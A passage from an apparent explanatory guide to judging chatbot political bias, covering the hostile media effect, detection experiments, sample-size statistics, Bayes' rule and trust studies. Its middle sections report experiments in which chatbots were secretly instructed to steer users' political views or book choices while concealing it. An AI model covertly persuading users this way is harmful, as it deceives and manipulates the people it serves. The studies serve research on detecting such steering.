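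Because of system prompts, the experiments' results also may not apply to the apps on people's phones. Törnberg and Schimmel used no system prompt, and Timoneda reached GPT, Claude and Grok through developer interfaces, where the instructions in the companies' own apps do not normally apply. If the system prompt in Dana's app includes an instruction to avoid opinions on contested topics, she may get a refusal to a question the model answered in the experiments.

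A new release can change both which users a system answers and what it tells them. Timoneda ran the abortion script on Grok 3 in February 2026, five months before testing Grok 4.3. Grok 3 rarely took a position until the user had pressed twice, and then it accommodated both sides, with positions averaging 9.2 for strong liberals and 1.9 for moderate conservatives. Grok 4.3 took positions earlier, and its averages for strong liberals were between 3.9 and 4.7 across the three replies. It still gave conservatives more restrictive answers than it gave strong liberals.

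An average alone would have hidden most of this change. Grok 3 averaged 5.10 and Grok 4.3 averaged 4.72 when refusals were scored at the midpoint. Timoneda can't say whether xAI intended the change, although it fits the company's public aims.

Timoneda could compare the releases only because he had saved the February conversations. Grok 3 is no longer available, so nobody can repeat a question to check an answer that a user posted that month.

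## How a reader's own politics shape the judgement

People can disagree about a chatbot's politics even when they read the same reply. Suppose Dana usually votes Republican and her neighbour Luis usually votes Democratic. Dana shows him the reply about the worst president, which named James Buchanan and then two modern Republicans.

Dana thinks the chatbot went out of its way to criticise her party. Luis points out that Buchanan was a Democrat and the chatbot named him ahead of two presidents Luis considers much worse, so he decides it is protecting Republicans. Psychologists call this pattern the hostile media effect, in which partisans on both sides see the same coverage as biased against them.

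### The 1985 experiment

In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), Vallone, Ross and Lepper describe two letters that *Time* magazine printed about the same article on Ronald Reagan's 1980 presidential campaign. One reader called the article "a slick hatchet job", and the other asked why the magazine hadn't simply endorsed him.

The researchers had trouble reproducing this disagreement. Three days before the 1980 election, they telephoned 160 registered voters, and 66 percent said the media had been fair. Among those who saw bias, 89 percent said it was against their own candidate, but supporters of different candidates may have been following different news. After the election, the researchers had supporters of Reagan and Jimmy Carter rate the same articles, and found no general tendency to see bias against their own side. Few of these participants felt strongly about either man, and most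 no longer cared about the campaign.

So the researchers looked for a subject that people felt more strongly about. In September 1982, Christian militiamen massacred civilians in Beirut's Sabra and Chatilla refugee camps, shortly after the Israeli army had moved into the west of the city. People argued bitterly about how far Israel was responsible. The researchers showed 144 Stanford students the same 36 minutes of American network news about the massacre, made up of six segments. Of the students, 68 described themselves as pro-Israeli, 27 as pro-Arab and 49 as neutral or mixed. The table shows their average answers.

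| Question | Pro-Israeli | Neutral or mixed | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| How did the programmes treat Israel? (1 = biased against, 5 = fair, 9 = biased in favour) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| What share of references to Israel were favourable? | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| What share were unfavourable? | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| What share of neutral viewers would turn more against Israel? | 68% | 65% | 37% |

Vallone and colleagues proposed two mechanisms. One is that partisans hold the coverage to different standards. A student who is sure that the evidence overwhelmingly favours one side will think it unfair for a report to give both sides equal weight. The other is that partisans perceive or remember different content, which would explain why the two groups reported such different shares of favourable references. When the researchers controlled for what students thought the programmes had contained,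 the groups still disagreed about how biased the programmes were, so both mechanisms seem to contribute.

Dana and Luis disagree mainly about standards. Both see that the reply names one Democrat and two Republicans, but they have different ideas of what a fair list would look like. If Dana remembered only the Republicans a week later, that would be a difference in perception too.

Students who said they knew more about the conflict saw more bias against their own side. They may have noticed more facts that the programmes left out, but they also tended to care more about the conflict, and the researchers could not fully separate the effects of knowledge and caring. This complicates the advice to test a chatbot on a familiar subject, because someone who knows the subject well will catch more errors in an answer but may also be quicker to see hostility in it.

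The experiment doesn't show which side was wrong, because the researchers had no objective measure of fairness. The neutral students' answers were closer to those of the pro-Israeli students on every question in the table, which might suggest that the programmes were somewhat hostile to Israel. But neutral students who knew about as much as the typical partisan gave ratings midway between those of the two sides.

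Researchers have since found the effect in many other settings. *The Media Bias Taxonomy* (2023), a review of research on media bias, reports that the effect is stronger in people with more extreme party affiliations. The review also warns that how well ratings measure bias depends on how representative the raters are.

### Does it happen with chatbots?

To show a hostile media effect for chatbots, researchers would have to find that people of opposite politics each see the same reply as tilted toward the other side. Surveys in which Democrats and Republicans rate identical answers, such as Hall's, come closest to this design. A gap between the parties' ratings would not be enough, because if Republicans call an answer far left and Democrats call it slightly left, only the Republicans think it is biased against them.

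Other direct evidence comes from people's ratings of a whole product. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, people who had received no warning about ChatGPT rated its bias on a scale from strongly right-wing to strongly left-wing. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think it was biased against their own party. That could be a hostile media effect, but Republicans may also have heard complaints about "woke AI" from right-wing media, or ChatGPT may in fact have been biased against their party.

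The effect should make both parties suspicious, so Democrats should see more bias against Democrats than Republicans do. But in Elon University's 2024 poll, Republicans saw more bias against Democrats than Democrats did.

The rest of the case relies on an imperfect analogy with news. The students in 1985 inferred that the programmes' editors personally opposed their side, whereas some chatbot users believe a chatbot has no opinions. The students also had to remember 36 minutes of television, while Dana and Luis can reread a reply and count the names in it. Rereading should reduce disagreement about what the reply contains, but not about what it ought to contain. A chatbot that accommodates its users also gives them fewer answers to resent.

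It is still reasonable to guess that the hostile media effect applies to chatbots, so that people see balanced answers as biased against their side on subjects they feel strongly about, such as abortion. The effect would probably be weaker for a dull ballot measure, since an attempt to find it among Reagan and Carter supporters failed.

### Slant that readers agree with

Partisans may also fail to notice slant in their own favour. Hinterreiter (2026), in *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias*, tested how well 214 Americans could find biased wording in short statements from news articles. Participants first read nine statements about Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, and six of the seven groups had a visual aid, such as highlighting on the biased words. Everyone then read six statements about abortion without any aid and clicked on the words they thought were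 biased. Three researchers had already marked the biased words, such as "Team Blue made a risky bet" in a statement about the Democrats' midterm campaign.

On average, participants found 32 percent of the words the researchers had marked as biased, and 76 percent of the words they clicked were marked. For every 100 marked words, they therefore found about 32 and wrongly clicked about 10 others.

Counting hits alone would reward a reader who clicked on everything. Hinterreiter therefore also calculated d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which measures how well someone tells biased words from unbiased ones:

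d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The hit rate, H, is the share of biased words that the reader marks, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of unbiased words they mark. The function z converts each share into standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent about 1, and 16 percent about −1.

Suppose three readers go through a text with 50 slanted sentences and 50 neutral ones:

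| Reader | Slanted sentences marked | Neutral sentences marked | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 25 (50%) | 8 (16%) | 0 − (−1) = 1 |
| Suspicious | 42 (84%) | 25 (50%) | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Guessing | 25 (50%) | 25 (50%) | 0 − 0 = 0 |

The suspicious reader catches far more slanted sentences than the cautious one, but only by also flagging half of the neutral ones. Both are equally good at telling slanted sentences from neutral ones, and their d′, which measures this ability, is about the same as the study's average of 1.08.

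Liberals and conservatives both had a lower d′ on statements that matched their politics, by roughly 0.3 compared with moderates. Moderates did better on statements that matched their own views, so the drop within each partisan group is probably smaller than 0.3. Hinterreiter concludes that partisans tend to overlook bias in statements they agree with.

Liberals nevertheless rated the statements they agreed with as more biased than moderates did, which is the opposite of a hostile media effect. Hinterreiter suggests that they sensed the bias but had trouble locating it because familiar phrases seem natural. The finding is less certain for conservatives, since the sample leaned liberal. The three researchers also agreed only moderately about which words were biased, so some of the participants' "misses" may have been reasonable disagreements.

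People's ratings of how biased a statement was closely followed their ratings of how emotional it was. Chatbots usually write calmly, so a reader who looks for heated language as a sign of bias could easily miss a slanted choice of arguments.

### Noticing a steered chatbot

Researchers can test detection more directly by secretly steering a chatbot and asking people afterwards whether they noticed. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had 149 Democrats and 150 Republicans chat with GPT-3.5. The researchers instructed the model to respond as a radical left Democrat, a radical right Republican or a neutral citizen, and to avoid words that would give this away. Participants asked about obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, a form that is harder to end. They also asked for advice on dividing a city's spare funds between schools, welfare,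 public safety and veterans.

The steering affected what people decided. After talking to the conservative version, Democrats cut the schools' share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the veterans' share by 5.5. One Republican initially agreed that laws should expand multifamily zoning, told the conservative version it had made "some great points", and ended up strongly opposed.

At the end, participants said whether they felt the models had been "biased in any way". Among those who had used a steered version, 54 percent answered "likely yes" or "definitely yes", the same share in each party. The published tables imply that 17 of the 111 people who had used the neutral version, or about 15 percent, also gave one of those answers. These rates give a d′ of about 1.1. The 54 percent includes both people the chatbot had steered toward their own party and people it had steered away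 from it, so it can't show which kind of steering is easier to notice.

People who correctly detected the bias were not significantly less influenced by it, but this is weak evidence that noticing doesn't help. The sample was small, and researchers can't randomly assign people to notice something. Fisher and colleagues also added detection to their model as a single term covering both steered versions. If noticing made people resist, it would move users of the liberal version to the right and users of the conservative version to the left, and these shifts could cancel out.

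People seem to notice commercial steering even less often. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a large catalogue. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored and promoted them in one of five ways. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Each participant's detection score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no bias.

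| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| A search engine listed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| A chatbot showed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| A chatbot tried to persuade, with instructions to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |
| A chatbot tried to persuade, without instructions to hide it | 61.2% | 17.9% |
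| A chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |

The low scores came mostly from people who noticed nothing. When the chatbot tried to persuade participants but wasn't told to hide it, only 22.3 percent of them reported any bias, but about 80 percent of the books those people named were sponsored. The 22.3 percent is the fairest figure to compare with the 54 percent in the political experiment. The score stayed low even when promotions were labelled, perhaps because participants didn't think of labelled promotion as bias.

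The gap between the two experiments may be due to their subject matter. People who identify with a party may watch for political bias more closely than shoppers watch for a favoured novel, and a model playing a radical partisan may be easy to spot.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Both experiments gave people a specific task and asked about bias soon afterwards. In ordinary use, a slanted remark might come up once in dozens of conversations about recipes and spreadsheets. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot service to study this kind of everyday use. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used the service for four weeks before the experiment. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

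For eight weeks, 1,422 people used a chatbot that was secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It was supposed to raise the subject only when it fitted naturally, at most once per conversation and in a sentence or two. Another 1,106 people used the same chatbot without the instruction. The remaining 632 also used it without the instruction, but finished with one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

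The covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, roughly ten times as much. One reason is that the covert chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people in its group never came across the subject. This happened even though the researchers had added features partway through to encourage conversations about the economy.

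At the end of the eight weeks, participants rated how far they agreed that the service "felt biased". People in the covert group agreed more than those with the unmodified chatbot, but only by 0.122 points on a five-point scale, or 0.12 standard deviations. That is equivalent to about one person in eight giving a rating one point higher. If the difference came entirely from the 60 percent who had encountered the subject, their ratings would have been about 0.2 points higher. By contrast, the open conversation raised ratings of bias by 1.28 standard deviations compared with a chat about autumn.

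People in the covert group were also slightly more likely to feel that the service was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues added these questions shortly before the final survey and treat the results as exploratory.

The study probably overstates how much an ordinary user would notice. Participants knew from the consent form that they might see persuasive material. All but the few who started out neutral also saw arguments against their own view, which a hostile media effect should make more noticeable. The experiment did not test arguments that agreed with participants' views, but they would probably have noticed those even less.

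### False alarms and misses

In the experiment by Fisher and colleagues, 118 people thought their chatbot was biased, and 101 of them were right, partly because nearly two thirds of the participants had used a steered version. Suppose instead that only 100 of 1,000 users had one. At the same rates, 54 of these 100 would notice the bias and 46 would not, while 15 percent of the other 900, or 135 people, would wrongly think their chatbot was biased. Only 29 percent of the accusations would be correct. Real chatbots do not divide neatly into steered and neutral, but both kinds of mistake can be common at once.

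People are probably more likely to see slant that isn't there when an answer challenges them on a subject they know and care about, and more likely to miss slant when they agree with it or when it lies in what a chatbot puts first or mentions in passing. Dana would probably notice if a list of great presidents left out her favourite Republican, but might not notice a missing Democrat.

Luis would notice the missing Democrat, so Dana has good reason to show him the replies she thinks are fair as well as the ones that annoy her. If both think a reply leans left, that is better evidence than Dana's opinion alone, because Luis has no partisan reason to see a left-wing slant. If each thinks a reply favours the other's party, they can't conclude that it is neutral, because one of them may be right.

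## What a handful of answers can and cannot show

Even when Dana and Luis agree that a reply leans left, they have judged only that reply. Dana wants to judge the chatbot, and her three replies are a small sample of the answers it might give to political questions. The numbers in the examples about her are made up to keep the arithmetic easy.

### Three answers as a sample

Suppose Dana had drawn three political questions at random from a long list and received three fair answers. If 63 percent of the chatbot's answers were slanted, each answer would have a 37 percent chance of being fair, and the chance of three fair answers would be 0.37³, or about 5 percent. By convention, statisticians reject an assumption if it gives the observed result less than a 5 percent chance. Dana could therefore conclude, with 95 percent confidence, only that no more than about 63 percent of the chatbot's answers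 are slanted. After n fair answers in a row, the upper limit on the slanted share is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Random questions, all answered fairly | Highest plausible share of slanted answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |

Surgeons have the same problem when an operation has not yet gone wrong. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a shortcut. If none of n patients has had a complication, and n is above 30, the upper limit on the complication rate is about 3/n.

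The chatbot's true share of slanted answers could be zero, so treating the 63 percent upper limit as the likely figure would be badly misleading. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such cautious limits can backfire when people base further decisions on them, and recommends combining the data with what is already known.

Dana judged two of her three replies to be slanted. The usual margin-of-error formula, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), puts the chatbot's share of slanted answers between 13 and 120 percent. If all three replies had been fair, the formula would have given a margin of zero, as if she could be certain. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which describes the averages of large samples, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using the theorem with fewer than a few hundred data points. An exact calculation for Dana's replies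 gives a range of 9 to 99 percent.

Even that range is valid only if the questions were chosen at random. Dana picked hers because she thought they might reveal a political lean, so we can't infer much from the answers about how the chatbot handles zoning or trade.

### The law of small numbers

According to the law of large numbers, the average of a large random sample will probably be close to the average of the population it came from. People often expect small samples to be just as reliable, so three answers from a chatbot can feel like enough. *Belief in the law of small numbers* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1971; reprinted 1982) describes this mistake.

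Tversky and Kahneman handed out a questionnaire at meetings of the Mathematical Psychology Group and the American Psychological Association. They described an experiment on 20 people whose statistically significant result had confirmed a theory, and asked how likely 10 more people, analyzed separately, were to produce a significant result. The median answer was 85 percent. If the true effect is as large as the first experiment suggested, the chance is slightly less than half, because results from 10 people are noisier than results from 20. The people who made this mistake had much more research training than most chatbot users.

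If a chatbot has no preference between the parties but writes poems of random length, someone who asks for three pairs of poems has a one in four chance of seeing the same party get the longer poem all three times. Dana asked for only one pair, so one party was bound to get the longer poem unless the two were equally long.

People also trust large samples too little. Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2017), in *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, paid participants for accurate judgements about coin flips. The participants overestimated how often short sequences would be balanced between heads and tails, and underestimated how often large samples would come close to the expected share of heads. Someone who made both errors would put too much trust in three replies to their own questions and too little in a test with 1,350 pairs, like Anthropic's.

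Dana also generalised from questions about presidents to one about a ballot measure. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) studied how people who have seen a model answer one question predict how it will do on others. Their predictions followed a regular pattern but did not always match the models' performance. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse than less capable ones on the tasks people chose to give them. That research covered ability, and nobody seems to have measured how people generalise about political slant.

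### Why new topics help more than repeats

Suppose Dana has time for ten more questions. She could ask about abortion ten times, or about ten topics once each. She scores the slant of each answer and wants to know the chatbot's average slant across all political topics. If she asks about m randomly chosen topics r times each, the variance of her average, which measures how far it is likely to be from the true one, is

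B/m + W/(mr)

B is the variance between topics, or how much the chatbot's typical slant differs from one topic to the next. W is the variance within a topic, or how much its answers differ when she asks about the same thing again. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the same formula for tests of language models in general. With B = 1 and W = 0.25, Dana's options look like this:

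| How she uses ten questions | Variance | Typical error (square root) |
|---|---|---|
| One topic, ten times | 1 + 0.025 = 1.025 | 1.01 |
| Two topics, five times each | 0.5 + 0.025 = 0.525 | 0.72 |
| Five topics, twice each | 0.2 + 0.025 = 0.225 | 0.47 |
| Ten topics, once each | 0.1 + 0.025 = 0.125 | 0.35 |

If she asks only about abortion, repeated questions shrink the second term but leave the first at 1, because abortion may be an unusual topic for this chatbot. New topics are better whatever the values of B and W, because the second term is W/10 for any ten questions, and the first is smallest when each question covers a different topic.

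In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 programming problems, five times each. Even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the median model's margin of error by at most 14 percent, because the models got the same result on all five attempts at about 80 percent of the problems. Free-text answers about politics probably vary more, which would make repeats more useful.

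The questions also have to cover sufficiently different topics. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a model on sets of 100 school maths problems. When every problem in a set came from a different template, the standard deviation of scores across sets was 2.7 percentage points. When each set contained ten variants of each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. Ten questions about Trump may be more like ten variants of one problem than questions on ten different topics.

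The type of question matters as well. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026), nine models voted on 48 real Swiss referendums. Models that look left-wing on abstract questionnaires sided mostly with centrist parties on the referendums. Two of the models voted no on 83 to 94 percent of them, whether the proposal was progressive or conservative. A user who tried three proposals from one side on either model would probably get three noes and conclude that it favored the other side.

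How a user words a question adds more variation. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) had 11 models write passages for, against and neutrally about 14 political topics in 16 languages. The researchers then scored where each neutral passage fell between the same model's passages for and against the topic. Differences between passages with the same model, topic and language but different prompts accounted for 88 percent of the variance in these scores. This share stayed the same when the models always chose the most likely next word, so random sampling was not the cause. But the researchers attribute at most 45 percent of the variation between these passages to the prompts, and some of the rest may be error in the automated scoring.

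W is far larger than B in that data, so new topics have a smaller advantage, but they still have one. Even if differences between topics accounted for all of the other 12 percent of the variance, ten prompts on one topic would give a variance of 0.12 + 0.088 = 0.208, while one prompt on each of ten topics would give 0.012 + 0.088 = 0.1.

Averages over many questions are much steadier than single answers. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) gave psychological questionnaires to 50 models and repeated some items. For three items with identical prompts, the two answers matched exactly in 70.5 percent of cases, and their correlation was 0.55. For each model's average answer over 35 repeated items, the correlation between the two rounds was 0.915.

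An average near the centre doesn't prove that a chatbot is moderate. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave the Political Compass Test to eight open-weight models, using 300 combinations of language, wording and answer format. The smallest model scored close to the centre, but its answers leaned left exactly as often as random guesses would have. Asking about a statement and then its opposite, as Brookings did, can reveal such guessing.

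### How far one answer should change a belief

Dana did not start from nothing, because her colleague had already told her that chatbots lean left. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a new piece of evidence should change such a belief. Suppose a biased chatbot would slant its answer to a certain question 60 percent of the time and a fair one 20 percent of the time, perhaps by chance or through clumsy wording. If Dana thinks the two kinds of chatbot equally likely and gets a slanted answer, the probability that hers is biased becomes

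(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 75 percent

The calculation is quicker with odds. A slanted answer is three times as likely from a biased chatbot as from an unbiased one (60 / 20 = 3), so it turns odds of 1 to 1 into 3 to 1. If Dana had started at 80 percent, the same answer would have taken her to 92 percent. Luis, starting at 20 percent, would end at 43 percent. They could both reason perfectly and still disagree about whether the chatbot is probably biased.

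Fair answers are evidence too. A biased chatbot gives one 40 percent of the time and a fair chatbot 80 percent of the time, so each fair answer halves the odds that the chatbot is biased. If these rates applied to all three of Dana's questions, her two slanted replies and one fair one would give odds of 3 × 3 × ½ = 4.5 to 1, or an 82 percent probability of bias. She shrugged at the balanced reply on abortion, and leaving it out would have given her 90 percent. This multiplication is valid only if the answers are independent. Three nearly identical replies to the same question are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

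Nearly every chatbot gives slanted answers to some questions. Suppose that a biased chatbot slants its answer to the question about the worst president 90 percent of the time, and a chatbot that is fair on most subjects does so 80 percent of the time. If the odds that a chatbot is biased start out even, a slanted answer raises the probability only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or 53 percent. If Dana's last question had those rates, her three replies would leave her at 63 percent instead of 82.

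Real questions can be nearly this uninformative. The six models that Törnberg and Schimmel tested were closer to Democrats on 70 to 77 percent of questions from unidentified users. Suppose Dana knows she is using either the 70 percent model or the 77 percent model, but not which. A Democratic-sounding answer to one of those questions would raise the probability that she is using the 77 percent model from 50 to only 52 percent.

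Amayuelas and colleagues found a similar pattern when an AI judge compared 12,318 pairs of passages for and against a position. It rated 14.5 percent of all pairs as uneven, but 25 to 40 percent of those on gender, immigration and climate change. All 11 models did worse on those three topics than on the rest. The overall rate depends on the judge, since two others rated fewer pairs as uneven, but all three judges found the same topics to be the worst.

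An uneven answer about immigration may still be a real fault, but it gives Dana little reason to think that another app would do better. To choose between two apps, she should put the same questions to both, so that a question that every chatbot answers badly counts equally against each.

### Twenty screenshots for each side

Most people see other users' results as well as their own, and users mainly share the odd ones. Suppose 1,000 people each ask a chatbot one political question. The chatbot has no lean on average, but 2 percent of its answers are oddly hostile to Democrats and another 2 percent are oddly hostile to Republicans, which makes 20 of each. A Republican whose friends share only the answers hostile to Republicans will see 20 examples of anti-Republican bias and none of the other 980 answers.

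A screenshot is weak evidence of a general lean because somebody would almost certainly have one to share whether or not the chatbot leaned. To learn more from the screenshots, readers would need to know how many people asked and how many odd answers leaned the other way. If users had found 200 odd answers against Republicans and 20 against Democrats, and both sides were equally keen to share them, the chatbot would very probably be slanted. Independent repeats also help, as they did with the Trump poem.

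A single user can select answers in the same way. Someone who asks this chatbot 20 questions has a 56 percent chance of getting at least one odd answer and may well remember only that one.

Even if far fewer than 2 percent of answers are odd, users can still collect plenty of screenshots. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT answers in real use showed signs of political bias, according to The Decoder. That would still allow up to 100 such answers in every million. The estimate also counts answers on nonpolitical topics, such as recipes and homework. If about 3.3 percent of answers are political, as in the WildChat collection, it allows up to one biased answer in roughly 330 political ones. By the surgeons' rule, Dana would need about 1,000 fair answers in a row to confirm a rate that low.

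### What a small test can prove

Small tests are much better at showing that something happens than at showing how often. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Structured programming* (1969) that testing can be used to show the presence of bugs, "but never to show ...". A program accepts far too many inputs for anyone to try more than a tiny fraction. The same is true of a chatbot, so no number of fair answers can prove that it is never slanted. But one answer in favour of legal abortion is enough to disprove a company's claim that its chatbot never takes sides on abortion.

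One genuine screenshot can prove that ChatGPT refused to praise Trump, but showing that it favours Democrats in general takes many answers on many topics. Dijkstra was thinking of programs with a precise definition of a correct result, which political answers rarely have. A claim that a chatbot did something is therefore safest when readers can check the behaviour without deciding what a fair answer would be, as they can with a refusal or an image of a Black Founding Father.

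A paired request makes a small test more informative because it controls for the topic. Miller gives a formula for the benefit when two models answer the same questions. If their scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, comparing them question by question halves the variance of the difference. The same formula applies when a user asks one chatbot for poems about two presidents, since whatever makes it write long or short poems that day affects both.

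Pairing does not remove chance, but repeating the test a few times can make chance an unlikely explanation. Dana suspected beforehand that the chatbot preferred Democrats. If she asked for five pairs in new chats, varying the order, a chatbot with no preference would write the longer poem about the Democrat every time in about 3 percent of such tests (1 in 32). That result would therefore be good evidence that the chatbot writes longer poems about this Democrat than about this Republican, but it would not show how the chatbot treats other politicians.

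Finally, a user may care about only one issue. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on measuring with language models, advises researchers to decide first which conditions a score should generalise over. If Dana wants to know only how the chatbot treats abortion, differences between topics add no error, so B drops out of the formula. An estimate from ten answers about abortion then has a variance of 0.025, compared with 1.025 when it is used to measure the chatbot's politics in general.

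She should still vary the wording. Amayuelas and colleagues used ten neutral prompts for each combination of model, topic and language. The results were reliable for a topic and language across all the models (0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect) but unreliable for any single combination (0.40). A user testing one chatbot on one issue is measuring a single combination, and may need several dozen answers to place the chatbot precisely.

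Dana had one issue in mind from the start, the local ballot measure, but none of her three questions was about it. She could have asked for the best case for and against the measure, in a few different wordings, and compared the answers with the official voter guide.

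## How a verdict changes trust and use

A verdict of political bias can affect whether a user believes a particular answer, trusts the product, trusts AI in general, or keeps using the chatbot, and these do not always change together. After Dana decided that her chatbot leans left, she read about the ballot measure elsewhere, but she might still ask the chatbot for a recipe that evening and trust the reply.

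Whatever Dana thinks of a chatbot, she can believe its answer about when the polls close because she can check it on an official website. If she stops trusting ChatGPT, she can move to Claude without thinking any worse of AI. She may also keep using a chatbot for convenience even though she distrusts it. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a study of why people choose particular chatbots, ChatGPT users rated its interface and fit with their work as more important reasons for adopting it than better output.

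### A warning before the conversation

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, by Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison, provides the clearest evidence of how believing a chatbot is biased affects users. Each of the 2,144 American participants held at least one of six beliefs that academic economists generally reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. In December 2025 and January 2026, each participant discussed one of these beliefs with ChatGPT for three rounds. The researchers had instructed the model, GPT-4.1, to argue for the economists' view without inventing evidence.

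Before the conversation, they randomly assigned participants to four groups:

- The control group saw only a waiting screen.
- A second group read that AI systems can be biased despite their developers' efforts, with no mention of a direction.
- A third group read a light partisan warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party they opposed.
- The last group read a strong version, which added Sam Altman's political donations and statements and a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

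Participants rated their agreement with the mistaken belief from 0 to 4, before and after talking to ChatGPT. Agreement fell by 1.20 points in the control group, 0.93 points after the light partisan warning and 0.86 points after the strong one. The strong warning reduced persuasion by 28 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 16 to 40 percent), and the light one reduced it by 23 percent. In the control group, 34.4 percent of participants gave up the belief completely, compared with 22.1 percent after the strong warning.

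The warning that didn't say which side ChatGPT favored had almost no effect. People apparently became more resistant because they thought ChatGPT might favor the other side, not because they thought it might be wrong. Adding details about Altman to the claim about training data made little difference, so a short accusation may have almost as much effect as a longer one.

In DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, participants who read the strong warning wrote more and argued more, according to a language model's comparison of pairs of transcripts. The researchers had considered that suspicious participants might stop paying attention instead. There was little sign that warned participants dismissed ChatGPT's arguments more often, and their opinions still moved almost three quarters as far as the control group's. People can therefore suspect a chatbot of working for the other side and still accept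 much of what it tells them.

The strong warning had smaller effects on trust and future use. The last column of the table shows each effect as the chance that a randomly chosen person who read the warning would give a lower rating than one from the control group. The percentages are based on the assumption that ratings follow a bell curve, and 50 percent would mean no effect.

| What participants rated | Effect of the strong warning, in standard deviations | Chance of a lower rating |
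|---|---|---|
| How persuasive ChatGPT had been | −0.31 | 59% |
| How likely they were to use ChatGPT to challenge their opinions in future | −0.20 | 56% |
| How much they trusted AI chatbots to give reliable information | −0.10 | 53% |

The effect was largest for the conversation participants had just finished and smallest for chatbots in general. None of the questions covered everyday use, and people who no longer want ChatGPT to challenge their politics may still use it to write emails.

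The researchers changed these participants' beliefs with a message and did not have them test ChatGPT for bias, so the experiment is a better guide to the effect of Dana's colleague than to that of her three questions. Dana might hold her belief more firmly than the participants did because she saw the evidence herself, or less firmly because she knows how little of it there was. Her test could also have found no bias and raised her trust in the chatbot, whereas the partisan messages only alleged bias. The 28 percent figure therefore doesn't measure how much people's beliefs change when they test a chatbot themselves.

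### When a chatbot contradicts its party label

A chatbot can also lose trust by taking a position that users don't expect from its supposed politics. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) asked 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans to choose a political issue and write down their position. Each participant then discussed the issue with a chatbot that played a member of their own party or the other party and either agreed or disagreed with them.

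The researchers mainly wanted to know whether surprising conversations reduce hostility between the parties, and they found a reduction immediately afterwards. Trust in AI was an exploratory outcome, meaning they had not registered it in advance. The table compares three groups with participants whose chatbot belonged to their own party and agreed with them. The two outcomes have different scales, so the numbers are comparable only within a column.

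| The chatbot's party and position | Trust in AI | Satisfaction with the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Own party, disagreed | −0.50 | −0.80 |
| Other party, agreed | −0.45 | −0.28 |
| Other party, disagreed | −0.26 | −0.71 |

Participants' satisfaction depended mostly on whether the chatbot agreed with them, while their trust depended more on whether its position fitted its party. For example, a Republican would typically have enjoyed talking to a "Democratic" chatbot more if it shared their view on guns than if it argued back, but would have trusted AI less afterwards.

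One explanation is that people distrust a source whose politics they can't identify. Another is that the chatbot seemed bad at imitating a partisan. Participants rated the chatbots that defied expectations as less accurate representatives of their parties. A Democrat who sees a supposedly Democratic chatbot attack abortion rights may conclude that AI is poor at imitating Democrats, which would be a complaint about competence rather than bias.

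Commercial chatbots don't normally introduce themselves as Democrats or Republicans, but users may assign them a party anyway. Someone who picks Grok because of Elon Musk's politics and gets a left-leaning answer may feel a similar mismatch. It's unclear how long any loss of trust would last, because the follow-up survey at least four weeks later didn't measure trust. Most of the other effects had disappeared by then.

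### Fact-checks from the left and the right

If people trust a chatbot's answers less when they see it as politically distant, a left-wing chatbot should have trouble convincing conservatives that a headline is true. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested this with 705 Americans and two versions of GPT-5.1. One version searched only left-leaning outlets and reflected a left-leaning ideology, and the other did the same for the right. Both also tried to consult fact-checking sites such as Snopes.

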